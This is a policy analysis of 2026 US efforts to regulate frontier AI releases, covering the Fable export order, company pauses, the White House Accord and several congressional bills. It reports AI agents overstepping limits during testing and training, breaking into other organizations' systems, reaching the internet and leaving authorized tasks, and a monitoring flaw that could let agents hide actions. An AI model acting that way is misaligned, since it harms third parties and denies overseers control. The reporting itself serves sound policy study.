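Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic. The Pentagon had designated the company a "supply-chain risk" in February, after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic was still fighting the designation in court in June. After the export order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth boasted that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. Sacks had accused Anthropic in October 2025 of spreading fear to capture its regulators.

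This shows hostility but not why Lutnick acted, so retaliation remains speculation. Some evidence counts against it. The warning came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies much of its computing power. The government also restored both models within three weeks and asked another developer to limit its launch. A written explanation of the danger would have made the suspicion easier to test. Without one, even an official acting in good faith could not show that the company's politics had played no part.

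### The price of getting the models back

Lutnick lifted the controls in return for promises from Anthropic. According to Baran, the company agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on how to release future ones. Lutnick can require licenses again if Anthropic breaks these promises or circumstances change. Anthropic also said it would give officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and provide staff and computing power for government testing.

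Much of this resembles the review that the June 2 order describes as voluntary. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the order's process. A developer can still decline the review, but it now risks a letter from BIS like the one Anthropic received.

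Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to stop a dangerous release. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company asked for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed letting the government block a model if an outside assessment found its risks unacceptable, with safeguards against political favoritism. Under such a law, someone other than Anthropic or the Commerce Department would have assessed how serious the bypass was.

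## Voluntary restraint and the incidents before release, 2025–2026

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026, although no law required it to. Later that year, Anthropic and OpenAI delayed other work they considered too risky. If developers reliably stop when a model is dangerous, a law against dangerous releases may add little. But in 2026 AI models also got into other organizations' computers while their developers were still training or testing them, so a rule on public release might apply too late.

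### What the companies held back

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. On August 7 it said its next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28 and began releasing Astra in September with limits on the model's hacking abilities.

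On September 20, another OpenAI model gained limited access to the internet during training. The company again stopped training its most capable models, this time for 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably stayed within its authorized tasks.

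Anthropic made similar decisions after finding that its own models had broken into other organizations' systems. OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that the company paused outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking skills, and paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

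On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay. The company had put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January. He said that no particular incident had prompted this (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Scripps News) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

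OpenAI said that tighter security had caused significant costs and delays, and that its new monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Both companies gave up some speed for safety, though no law required it.

### Promises that a company can change

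The companies also decided for themselves when it was safe to resume. OpenAI restarted its large training run after concluding that its new safeguards were good enough. A model got onto the internet 23 days later. OpenAI contained the incident, so some of its safeguards worked, but it had been too confident in the others.

Outsiders could check only part of this. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI safety, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

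Anthropic's delay is even harder to verify. The blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, from Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see when training starts. The author accepts that Anthropic probably delayed something, because it had already told investors so in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. But Anthropic kept releasing the products that earn it money, including new versions of Fable and Mythos on November 9, ten days before its shares began trading.

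AI companies' written commitments have not been fully dependable. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), and no longer promised to pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic's policy had always allowed for revision. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its own safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

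Both companies had a reason for these exceptions, since a developer that stops alone may lose its customers to a less careful one. Suppose a three-month delay would cost Tarn, the imaginary developer, $50 million if its main rival waited too, but $300 million if the rival carried on. Tarn might accept the smaller loss for the sake of safety and refuse the larger one. A law that made both developers wait would save Tarn $250 million over waiting alone, which is an argument for legislation even if every executive is sincere.

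Anthropic delayed its next model nine months after dropping the pledge, so a company can weaken its promises and still show restraint. But the record covers only a few companies, in a year when a series of break-ins had embarrassed them. It is little evidence of what Tarn would do if it were short of money and had promised nothing.

### What the White House Accord can enforce

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The document is one page long. Each company agrees to four layers of control, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*:

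1. Technical controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The first layer lists cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and requires that models not get into computer systems in unintended ways. The accord therefore covers the period before release, which many licensing proposals would leave out.

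At a meeting on December 3, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the year. They also agreed to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, and to aim for a first board review by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Outsiders can at least see whether a company has hired an auditor on time.

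The quality of the audit will be harder to judge because the accord sets no common test and appoints no official auditor. Avani Desai, whose company sells this kind of assessment, asked in *Fortune* who would audit the auditors. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding."

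If Tarn signed the accord, its board could still release Tarn-4 after the auditor reported that the model's filter leaks, and no official could fine Tarn for breaking the accord. The government might still have an indirect remedy through the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices. If Tarn falsely told the public that it had working controls, the commission could argue that this was deception. That would punish the false claim rather than the release, so Tarn could avoid it by saying less about its controls.

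The accord says it may later make sense to turn the steps into law, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A law could add penalties and cover companies that had not signed.

### Where the incidents happened

Most of the incidents in the table come from KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns*. The visa case comes from MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), and the British case comes from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

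| Developer and date in 2026 | Stage | What the models reached | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, May | Test of hacking ability | Systems at three companies | Google disclosed it in September, after a newspaper asked |
| Anthropic, May to August | Testing | A State Department website, where agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications | Officials told Anthropic to help fix the affected systems |
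| OpenAI, July | Test of hacking ability | Parts of Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks |
| Anthropic, disclosed July 30 | Tests in another company's environment | Systems at three organizations | Anthropic paused such tests and some training |
| Anthropic, reported August 4 | Test by the UK's AI Security Institute | The live internet, where Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions | Anthropic began an analysis |
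| Meta, disclosed August 5 | Test run by a security company | Another company's systems | Meta blamed a mistake in the test's setup |
| OpenAI, September 20 | Training | The internet, to a limited extent | OpenAI paused training for 11 days |

The list is incomplete, since by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. The incidents were far less harmful than the catastrophes that frontier-safety laws describe, and nobody has linked a death to any of them. They are good evidence that developers could not reliably contain their models, but weaker evidence that a disaster is close.

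All seven incidents happened during training or testing, so a rule that applied only to public release would not have directly stopped any of them. Some of the models were already available to customers or soon would be. But the Anthropic models that broke into three organizations were running without their usual safeguards against hacking, because the testers wanted to see everything they could do.

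An authority that reviewed models before release seems unlikely to have noticed the same tendencies in an earlier model and demanded changes, because Anthropic admits that its own checks before release gave no warning of such severe misbehavior. A strict review of the public product could also have missed the danger at Hugging Face. After later testing, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack, so it could have satisfied a regulator about those products while its internal test was still unsafe.

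A release rule would be more useful for the next model. If Tarn-4 had attacked another company during a test, an official could refuse its release for that reason. OpenAI made much the same decision about GPT-6.1 Astra without a regulator. But officials can only act on incidents they know about, and Google's incident took about four months to become public. California's SB 53 probably wouldn't have forced an earlier report, because most of the incidents on its list involve death or injury. Jay Clayton, who leads the administration's task force on AI, said in October that it was considering mandatory reporting.

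### Covering training and internal use

The simplest response is to regulate how developers test and train their models. A law could require secure test environments, continuous monitoring and prompt reporting, without requiring approval for every experiment. OpenAI's monitoring system aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and staff must stop the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. An official who took a week to review each experiment would be too slow to stop an attack and would delay much harmless work.

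Occasional inspections would miss most incidents too. Anthropic found its three break-ins by reviewing 141,000 test runs. If each had occurred in a single run, an inspector who read a random 1 percent of the runs would have had about a 3 percent chance of finding any of them. An inspector could achieve more by checking whether a company's automatic monitoring works, for example by planting a fake attack and seeing how long staff take to notice it.

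Internal use also matters because developers increasingly use AI to build AI. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). Under a rule that covered only release, Tarn could spend a year using an unreviewed model to design the next one. A strict release rule might encourage this, because a model kept inside the company would need no approval.

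In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes closing this gap with legislation that would make risk assessments mandatory for training and internal use as well as sales, and create a power to block models whose safeguards have not kept up with their abilities. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that he also suggests a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days to prevent a model from developing its own successor without human involvement. Anthropic has started with 14 days, during which it won't use a new frontier model for research to make later models more capable.

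The company still allows the new model to work on safety during those 14 days, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides what counts as safety work. Safety work is hard to separate from other work. For example, if Tarn-4 helped write a program that finds errors in training data, the program could make the next model both safer and more capable. A legal waiting period would need someone outside the company to settle such cases, and that person would have to know a lot about unfinished research.

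Amodei would place evaluators inside the company with "employee-like access." They could see problems that a quarterly summary to the government would leave out. They would also see trade secrets, staff messages and perhaps customers' data, and one of them might later work for a rival. Giving more people access to the weights also gives spies more people to bribe or trick. Evaluators may need to question staff and watch tests, but most don't need a copy of the weights.

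Some of what evaluators learn would have to stay secret, because a public report on an unfixed weakness would help attackers. But if officials stopped Tarn's training run without saying why, people might suspect a political motive, as some did when the government restricted Fable. A court could examine the evidence in private, and officials could publish the reasons once Tarn had fixed the weakness.

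Compulsory testing carries a risk, since six of the seven incidents began in a test. Anthropic's models reached three organizations through a mistake in another company's test environment, and Mythos 5 misbehaved in a test run by a government institute. A law requiring more outside tests should therefore set security standards for the testers as well as the developers. Several pending bills in Congress would extend federal powers to development before release.

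### What a delay would cost in the race with China

The most common objection to slowing development is that other countries will not slow down. If American developers wait and Chinese developers continue, China may have the most powerful models, and the world may be no safer. Amodei wants the industry to slow down but rejects a complete halt, partly because he thinks "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first."

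The effect of a delay depends on the size of the American lead over China. Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate of a three-month gap between the best open and closed models is a rough guide to that lead, because Chinese companies now publish most of the strongest open models. A six-week delay by every American developer would use up about half of a three-month lead, or about a ninth of a one-year lead. Anthropic's delay uses up less of the lead than either fraction, because its American rivals are still working.

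Repeated delays add up. Suppose AI help doubles the speed at which models improve, and every American developer must wait 90 days before using a new model for research. Even with no AI help during the wait, researchers would make half their usual progress, so they would lose at most 45 days of progress. With two new models a year, they would lose up to 90 days a year. At that rate, a three-month lead would be gone in about a year, and a one-year lead in about four. The real loss would be smaller, because researchers could keep using older models.

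Both the lead and the length of a delay are uncertain. Test scores are a rough measure of ability, and Chinese companies may have better models they haven't published. But a shortage of advanced chips may keep them from using a strong model as widely as an American company could. Delays can also last longer than planned, and Anthropic has said it will extend its own if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Amodei, quoted by Tech Trenches, wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by keeping Mythos back from February to June.

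The objection is weaker against a rule on release alone, because Tarn could continue its research while it waited for permission to sell. Such a rule might even protect the lead, since a Chinese company can't download weights that Tarn hasn't published or train its own model on the answers of a model it can't use. Security rules can also protect the lead, because a thief who copied Tarn's weights could wipe it out in a day. A limit on training or internal research slows an American developer most, although the incidents of 2026 are an argument for rules at that stage.

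Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, starts from the same short lead but reaches a very different conclusion in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the United States could wait alone. He wants the country to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American developers resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

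Amodei seems to expect that American developers can make the risks very small without such an agreement. He and Lifland disagree mainly about how long the safety research will take, which nobody can reliably measure. Lifland's own premise also implies a risk in his plan, because if the American lead is three months and the talks take six, China could be ahead before the two governments agree, unless it also paused.

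## The bills in Congress, September 2025 to December 2026

The pause Eli Lifland wants would require a law, and one bill in Congress would impose something like it. Other proposals would let developers keep training but require them to submit to tests, hire outside assessors or build a way to shut their models down. None of these proposals had become law by December 2026.

To see how they differ, suppose that a company called Alder has revenue of $20 billion a year and has spent $40 billion on AI over the past three years. It used 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model called Alder-1. Alder's staff already use the model, and the company plans to offer it to the public from its own servers in three weeks. An outside assessor then finds that Alder-1 gives serious help with making a biological weapon and that its filter often fails.

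### A compulsory test without a pass mark

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025, two years after they proposed a licensing agency. The bill would have the Department of Energy, whose laboratories design nuclear weapons, run a testing program for advanced models. Developers of these models would have to take part and hand over their code, training data and weights on request. A developer that released a model without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day.

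The government's testers would try to defeat the model's safeguards and send Alder a report. But the bill bans release only by developers that don't take part or that withhold material. It does not require a model to pass, so Alder could apparently still release Alder-1 even if the testers confirmed the assessor's finding. The bill also sets no deadline for finishing a test, so it is unclear whether Alder could release the model before the test ended.

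Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would give the department a year to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could include licensing. The testing program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

Developers can object that a government store of weights from every leading company would be an extraordinary target for spies. Blumenthal answers critics of compulsory testing that companies have rushed unsafe products to market, so somebody outside the companies has to check those products. That is a good reason for testing, but most tests need only access to a running model. The department could ask for the weights only when a test required them, and examine them on the developer's premises.

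### What the FRONTIER Act requires before an emergency

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is the most detailed of the proposals. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026 with five original cosponsors, including Republican Scott Franklin and Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By November it had 11 cosponsors.

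A company's duties grow with its size. Any developer of a frontier model must publish a report on the model by the day of release and tell the government about a critical safety incident within 72 hours. A large developer must also publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an auditor each year to check that it does. It needs a current registration to develop or operate a frontier model. The registration is weaker than a license, because the company mainly has to say who owns it and how to reach it, and the bill gives officials no power to refuse a registration because a model is dangerous.

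Alder is in the top tier, so it must also hire an independent verification organization. The verifier judges whether Alder's plan is good enough, while an auditor checks whether Alder follows it. The verifier reports to Alder and the government at least every six months. Alder then has 14 days to say what it will fix, and the verifier has another seven days to say whether those fixes are adequate. The review covers models that Alder uses only internally, so the verifier could examine Alder-1 before its release.

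The verifier itself cannot stop a release. It is also immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it has assessed, unless the victim proves willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few firms might take the work, since one missed disaster could bankrupt them. But with this immunity, the main penalty a careless verifier faces is the loss of its license.

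### From a finding to an emergency order

The verifier must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if it decides that Alder-1's risks outweigh its benefits in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. It does not have to make this referral if it thinks the model is dangerous but its benefits outweigh its risks. The Secretary can act without a referral, and needs to find only that the risk is imminent.

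The 72-hour deadline applies to the verifier. The Secretary has no deadline and may decide to do nothing. If the Secretary does act, the procedure in the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives could run as follows:

| Time after the order reaches Alder | What happens |
|---|---|
| At once | A provisional order suspends or restricts Alder-1 |
| By day 10 | Alder may ask for a hearing |
| Within 30 days of that request | The Secretary must hold the hearing and decide |
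| By day 45 | The provisional order lapses unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final one |
| 90 days after a final order | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

The Secretary needs only a preliminary determination to issue a provisional order. Alder normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step by explaining in writing why the danger is too urgent to wait. The order can be narrower than a full shutdown. For example, it could bar the public from using the model until Alder improves the filter, but still let chosen hospitals use it.

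At the hearing, the Secretary must show Alder all the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill doesn't define that phrase. In federal contracting, where officials use it to suspend suppliers, it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a lower standard than "more likely than not". The Secretary may also choose who runs the hearing.

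A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons. If the Commerce Department has published test methods that bear on the danger, it must apply them and include the results. The Secretary can renew the order any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts. Alder can ask for the order to be lifted and must get an answer within 14 days.

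These deadlines also bind the Secretary. If Alder asks for a hearing on day 10 and the Secretary decides on day 40, the Secretary has only five days left to issue a final order. If the Secretary does not issue one by day 45, the restriction ends. The Secretary cannot issue another provisional order for the same conduct unless the facts are materially different.

Violating an order carries a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and willful violators can also go to prison for up to 10 years. The order covers altered versions of Alder-1 and later models that Alder trains largely on its output. But it binds only Alder, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. If Alder had already published the weights, anyone else who had downloaded them could keep using them.

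### When a judge could step in

Alder could challenge a provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds. Once the Secretary issued a final order, Alder could sue in the federal district court in Washington, which would have to set a schedule within 10 days. The order would stay in force unless the judge suspended it. The judge could overturn it if it was unlawful or arbitrary, but not merely because another decision seemed better. Alder could appeal to the federal appeals court in Washington.

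A Secretary could therefore suspend a model for 45 days and let the order lapse without ever having to defend the evidence to a judge. The controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 lasted only 18 days, so under the FRONTIER Act they could have ended before Anthropic could take any claim except a constitutional one to court.

Anthropic would still have been better off in other ways, because it would have received a written account of the danger and conditions for lifting the order. Congress would have received a copy within three days. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, argued after the Fable order that the lack of a proper procedure made federal legislation urgent, but it took no side on whether the order itself was wise.

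The FRONTIER Act would also stop the government from using other laws to get around this procedure. Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the procedure in its summary as the exclusive means of restricting a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, and the bill text applies this rule even to the president. But the rule covers a restriction only if officials rely substantially on that kind of risk. A Secretary who instead cited the danger of Chinese military access could argue that export controls still applied. Courts would then have to determine the official's real reason.

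A critic of the bill could reasonably object that it gives too much power to one political appointee, the Secretary. The Secretary must consult the new Under Secretary for AI Security, who would probably have more technical knowledge, but can overrule that official. Obernolte argues that the bill concentrates on the largest developers and gives them "clear rules of the road." The rules are clear about dates and documents but less clear about how dangerous a model has to be, and a hostile Secretary would have the most freedom on that question.

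### A switch for use after an accident

Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep a working way to shut down their most powerful systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

The Secretary could not use that power against Alder-1 on the assessor's finding alone, because nobody has been hurt. The model also has no sales from the previous year, so the act might not cover it at all. If Alder-1 had been on sale for two years and had helped someone kill 10 people, the Secretary might be able to use the power, but only if the act's list of incidents covered an attack in which a person misused the model.

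Companies would have to build the shutdown switch before anything went wrong, although an obvious objection to the shutdown power is that a disaster has to come first. Supporters want companies to be able to stop their systems during a breach. The duty to build the switch may be more valuable than the shutdown power. In the incidents of 2026, developers had to find out what their agents were doing before they could stop them. A tested switch would save time once developers knew.

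### A ban, a pause and a new agency

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in both chambers in September 2026. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, summarize a plan with three main parts:

- Nobody may ever develop or deploy artificial superintelligence.
- Developers must pause work on other advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency is running and has clear rules and a process for reviewing models.
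- The agency would then monitor frontier systems throughout their lives, have developers remove dangerous abilities and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

A company that broke the ban or evaded the pause would face the "corporate death penalty," which usually means the state dissolves it. A person could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders and Casar compare this to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

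It is unclear which systems the ban would cover. The sponsors' summary includes any system that can match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks," or that could easily be modified to do so, and any system able to plan and carry out the overthrow of the US government. Many people would say that the best models of 2026 already match humans at a broad range of tasks, so Alder-1 could be illegal for reasons unrelated to biology.

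Crowell & Moring describes different criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research, to break into secured systems and to keep running when someone tries to shut the system down. The ban would cover models that companies already sell if meeting any one of these were enough, but far fewer systems if all were required. The summary gives no threshold in computing power that would settle which systems are covered.

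Under the pause, Alder would have to stop developing advanced models whatever the assessor had found. The summary refers to pausing development, so Alder might argue that it could still sell a model it had already finished. The new agency would have to settle that question too, once it was set up.

Setting up an agency takes time. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened a year after Congress created it in 2010, and finished its main mortgage rules about 18 months after that. On a similar schedule, American development of advanced AI would stop for about two and a half years, much longer than most estimates of the American lead over China.

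Sanders and Casar would answer this partly with diplomacy, since their bill would make it US policy to seek a worldwide ban through treaties and export controls. The length of the pause would matter much less if other governments agreed. If they refused, the bill as summarized would still keep American developers waiting, while Lifland's plan would let them resume. Sanders also argues more broadly that the race itself is the mistake. In early December he told the Senate that it was "insane" to keep building a technology that many experts say nobody can control.

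### Anthropic's draft: ask a judge first

On October 16, 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers its own draft bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their models. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of the listed kinds would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

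The Commerce Department would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* adds that no other agency or official could halt a model's development, release or internal use. If this had been the law in June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would have had to convince a judge before Anthropic switched off Fable.

In Alder's case, the department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Alder-1 poses one of these kinds of risk, so the dispute would probably be about whether the danger was imminent. A judge can normally issue a temporary order within hours if the evidence is strong. But government lawyers would first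 have to turn an assessor's technical report into a case that a judge without scientific training could follow.

Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that, under the draft, the government could not block a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people. It also complains that the draft leaves out harms such as fraud, puts the power in one agency and could override stronger state laws.

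The complaint about the threshold also applies to the FRONTIER Act and California's SB 53, which use the same figures. Anthropic's draft lists fewer dangers than the FRONTIER Act, which also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and serious crimes that a model commits without human oversight. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

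An Anthropic spokesperson replied in The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* that the draft would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments" and would require tests, public findings and outside evaluation. Anthropic has an obvious interest in making it harder for officials to switch off its models, but having a judge decide first protects every developer from politically motivated orders and is closer to what the Supreme Court has required of film censors.

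Requiring a court order slows the government down, which matters most for open weights. Suppose Alder planned to publish the weights of Alder-1 tomorrow instead of hosting the model. The Secretary could forbid it tonight under the FRONTIER Act, but under Anthropic's draft the department would have to get a court order tonight. A law could let the Secretary stop publication for, say, five days while the government went to court. Alder would lose little from the delay if the government turned out to be wrong.

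### The same finding under each proposal

| Proposal | Who must act | How fast | On what proof | Who could reverse a restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal | Alder must take part in testing; nobody has to block the model | No deadline for the test | No pass mark | No order based on the result, so nothing to reverse |
| FRONTIER Act | The verifier must tell the Secretary of Commerce, who may issue an order | 72 hours for the verifier; no deadline for the Secretary | A preliminary determination, then adequate evidence at a hearing | The Secretary; a federal court after a final order |
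| AI Kill Switch Act | Nobody yet; the Secretary of Homeland Security may act after an incident | After the harm | A qualifying incident | Presumably the Secretary or a court |
| Sanders and Casar | Alder must stop developing advanced AI | Once the pause begins | None about this model | Congress, or the new agency once its rules are ready |
| Anthropic's draft | The evaluator must tell the Commerce Department, which may ask a judge for an order | 72 hours for the evaluator | A foreseeable, imminent risk of the listed kind | The judge or an appeals court |

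Under the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, Alder may release the model until an official chooses to act. If the Secretary of Commerce thought the assessor was exaggerating, or did not want to upset a friendly company, Alder-1 could go on sale in three weeks as planned. A simple remedy would be to require officials to give a written decision, with reasons, within a few days of a referral. They could still refuse to intervene, but Congress would know who had refused and why.

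### A small firm with the same dangerous skill

Now suppose the assessor finds the same skill in a model from Pell, an imaginary firm with 30 employees and annual revenue of $10 million. Pell used 5 × 10^25 operations, which would cost about $70 million at $2 an hour for an H100 chip.

That is below the threshold of 10^26 operations in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the FRONTIER Act. Even with perfect evidence, the Secretary of Commerce could not issue an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act, because the order can apply only to a frontier model. Pell also spent too little on computing, and earns too little, to be covered by the Kill Switch Act.

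Anthropic's draft would probably exempt Pell too. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that Anthropic based the draft on its June framework, which covers only developers with annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion.

The Sanders–Casar ban applies to any person or company, however small, but a model that is good at biology and mediocre at everything else is not superintelligence under the sponsors' summary. Whether the pause would stop Pell depends on what counts as advanced AI.

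Pell might also have less protection from the government than Alder. The FRONTIER Act bans the use of other laws to restrict frontier models, but Pell's model is not one, so the Commerce Department could still try to restrict it with an export-control letter like the one it sent Anthropic. Pell would get none of the act's guarantees of evidence, a hearing or an end date, and it would find a long lawsuit harder to afford than Alder would.

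Lawmakers sensibly exempt small firms to spare them the cost of audits, but an emergency order costs a firm nothing until officials find a danger. Congress could therefore keep the routine duties for large developers and apply the emergency power to any model proven able to help cause a catastrophe. Officials would still have to learn about Pell's model from a researcher, a customer or an employee, because Pell would have no duty to report it.

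### After the November elections

Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans to pass an AI bill. President Trump could then veto it. If everyone voted, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, including at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

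All the pending bills expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them and can revise them first. Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act would let states keep stricter laws, widen incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones with little human involvement. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte. She might not need his vote in the House, but she would need Republicans like him in the Senate.

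The most promising route to those votes had been a negotiation among Republican majority leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce a bill the following week. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted by Ya Libnan, describes the three senators' discussions.

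Their draft would give developers a "duty of care." The Secretary of Commerce could ask Alder to prove that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test Alder-1. The negotiators were also considering giving federal courts a role when the government wanted to block a model, and Alder could challenge the decision there. The plan would override some state laws. A duty of care can adapt as the technology changes, but Alder would not know what was reasonable until officials or judges decided some cases.

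The talks then stalled. Newsquawk, a financial news service, relayed a Punchbowl report, based on unnamed sources, that disagreements with Anthropic had put the agreement on hold. The dispute was reportedly over whether companies should only have to disclose risks or the Commerce Department should also have a continuing power to seek court orders. Anthropic's own draft includes a power to seek court orders, so if the report is right, the company probably objected to its details.

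Trump said in September that existing laws were enough, which suggests he would not sign a new one. Thune and Cruz will lose control of the Senate's agenda in January, but Democrats will still need Republican votes.

Incoming House members include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53. Crowell & Moring report that he wants independently verified safety standards, with fines for violations. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place. Senator Mark Warner has proposed testing models through the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal measurement agency. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI safety caucus.

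On December 4 the Associated Press found no clear consensus on which ideas could be included in a final law. Lawmakers had not settled whether the Senate should create a new committee to handle the subject.

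## Who should hold the power to stop a release

Today the developer usually decides whether to stop a release. The bills in Congress would give some of that power to a cabinet secretary, a judge or a new agency, and other proposals involve private assessors, voters or an international body. These possible decision-makers differ in what they know, who can pressure them and how quickly they can act.

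### Eight candidates

| Who decides | What they know | Whom they answer to | Speed | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Most about the model, little about secret threats | Owners and customers | Minutes | Releasing early to beat a rival |
| Paid assessor | What the developer lets it see | Its client and the licensing authority | Days or weeks | Leniency toward a big client |
| Expert agency | Test results from many developers | Ministers, legislators and courts | Weeks or months | Excessive caution, or deference to industry |
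| Minister or president | What advisers and spies report | Voters, directly or indirectly | Hours | Favoritism, or overreaction to a scare |
| Court | The evidence that each side presents | Higher courts | Hours for a temporary order, months for a full case | Trusting the wrong expert |
| Legislature | Hearings, staff research and lobbying | Voters | Months or years | Acting only after a disaster |
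| Public | Little about any one model | Nobody | Months for a referendum | Judging AI in general |
| International body | What governments share | Member governments | Months or years | Deadlock |

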